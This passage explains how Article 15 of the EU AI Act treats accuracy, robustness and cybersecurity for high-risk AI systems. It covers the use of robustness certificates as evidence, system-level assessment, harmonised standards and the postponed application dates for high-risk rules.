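Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or credit scoring, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act uses "robustness" to mean resistance to accidental errors and faults. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires protection appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte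 and colleagues conclude that the law does not expect complex models to resist every attack.

A provider could offer a certificate as evidence under either heading. The provider can measure the size of accidental changes much more easily than the size of changes an attacker chooses. But the radius may still be too small for accidental changes, since camera noise that shifts every value of a 224×224 photograph by one brightness level exceeds the radius of 1 in the example above.

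The duty also applies to the whole system. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results, so a certificate for the model would be only part of the evidence. Technical standards are supposed to supply the details. If the European Commission approves a standard for this purpose, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Where no approved standard specifies a radius, a provider has to justify one based on the risks of the particular use.

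Providers have more time to do this than the original Act gave them. An amendment postponing the rules for high-risk systems entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope reports in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).
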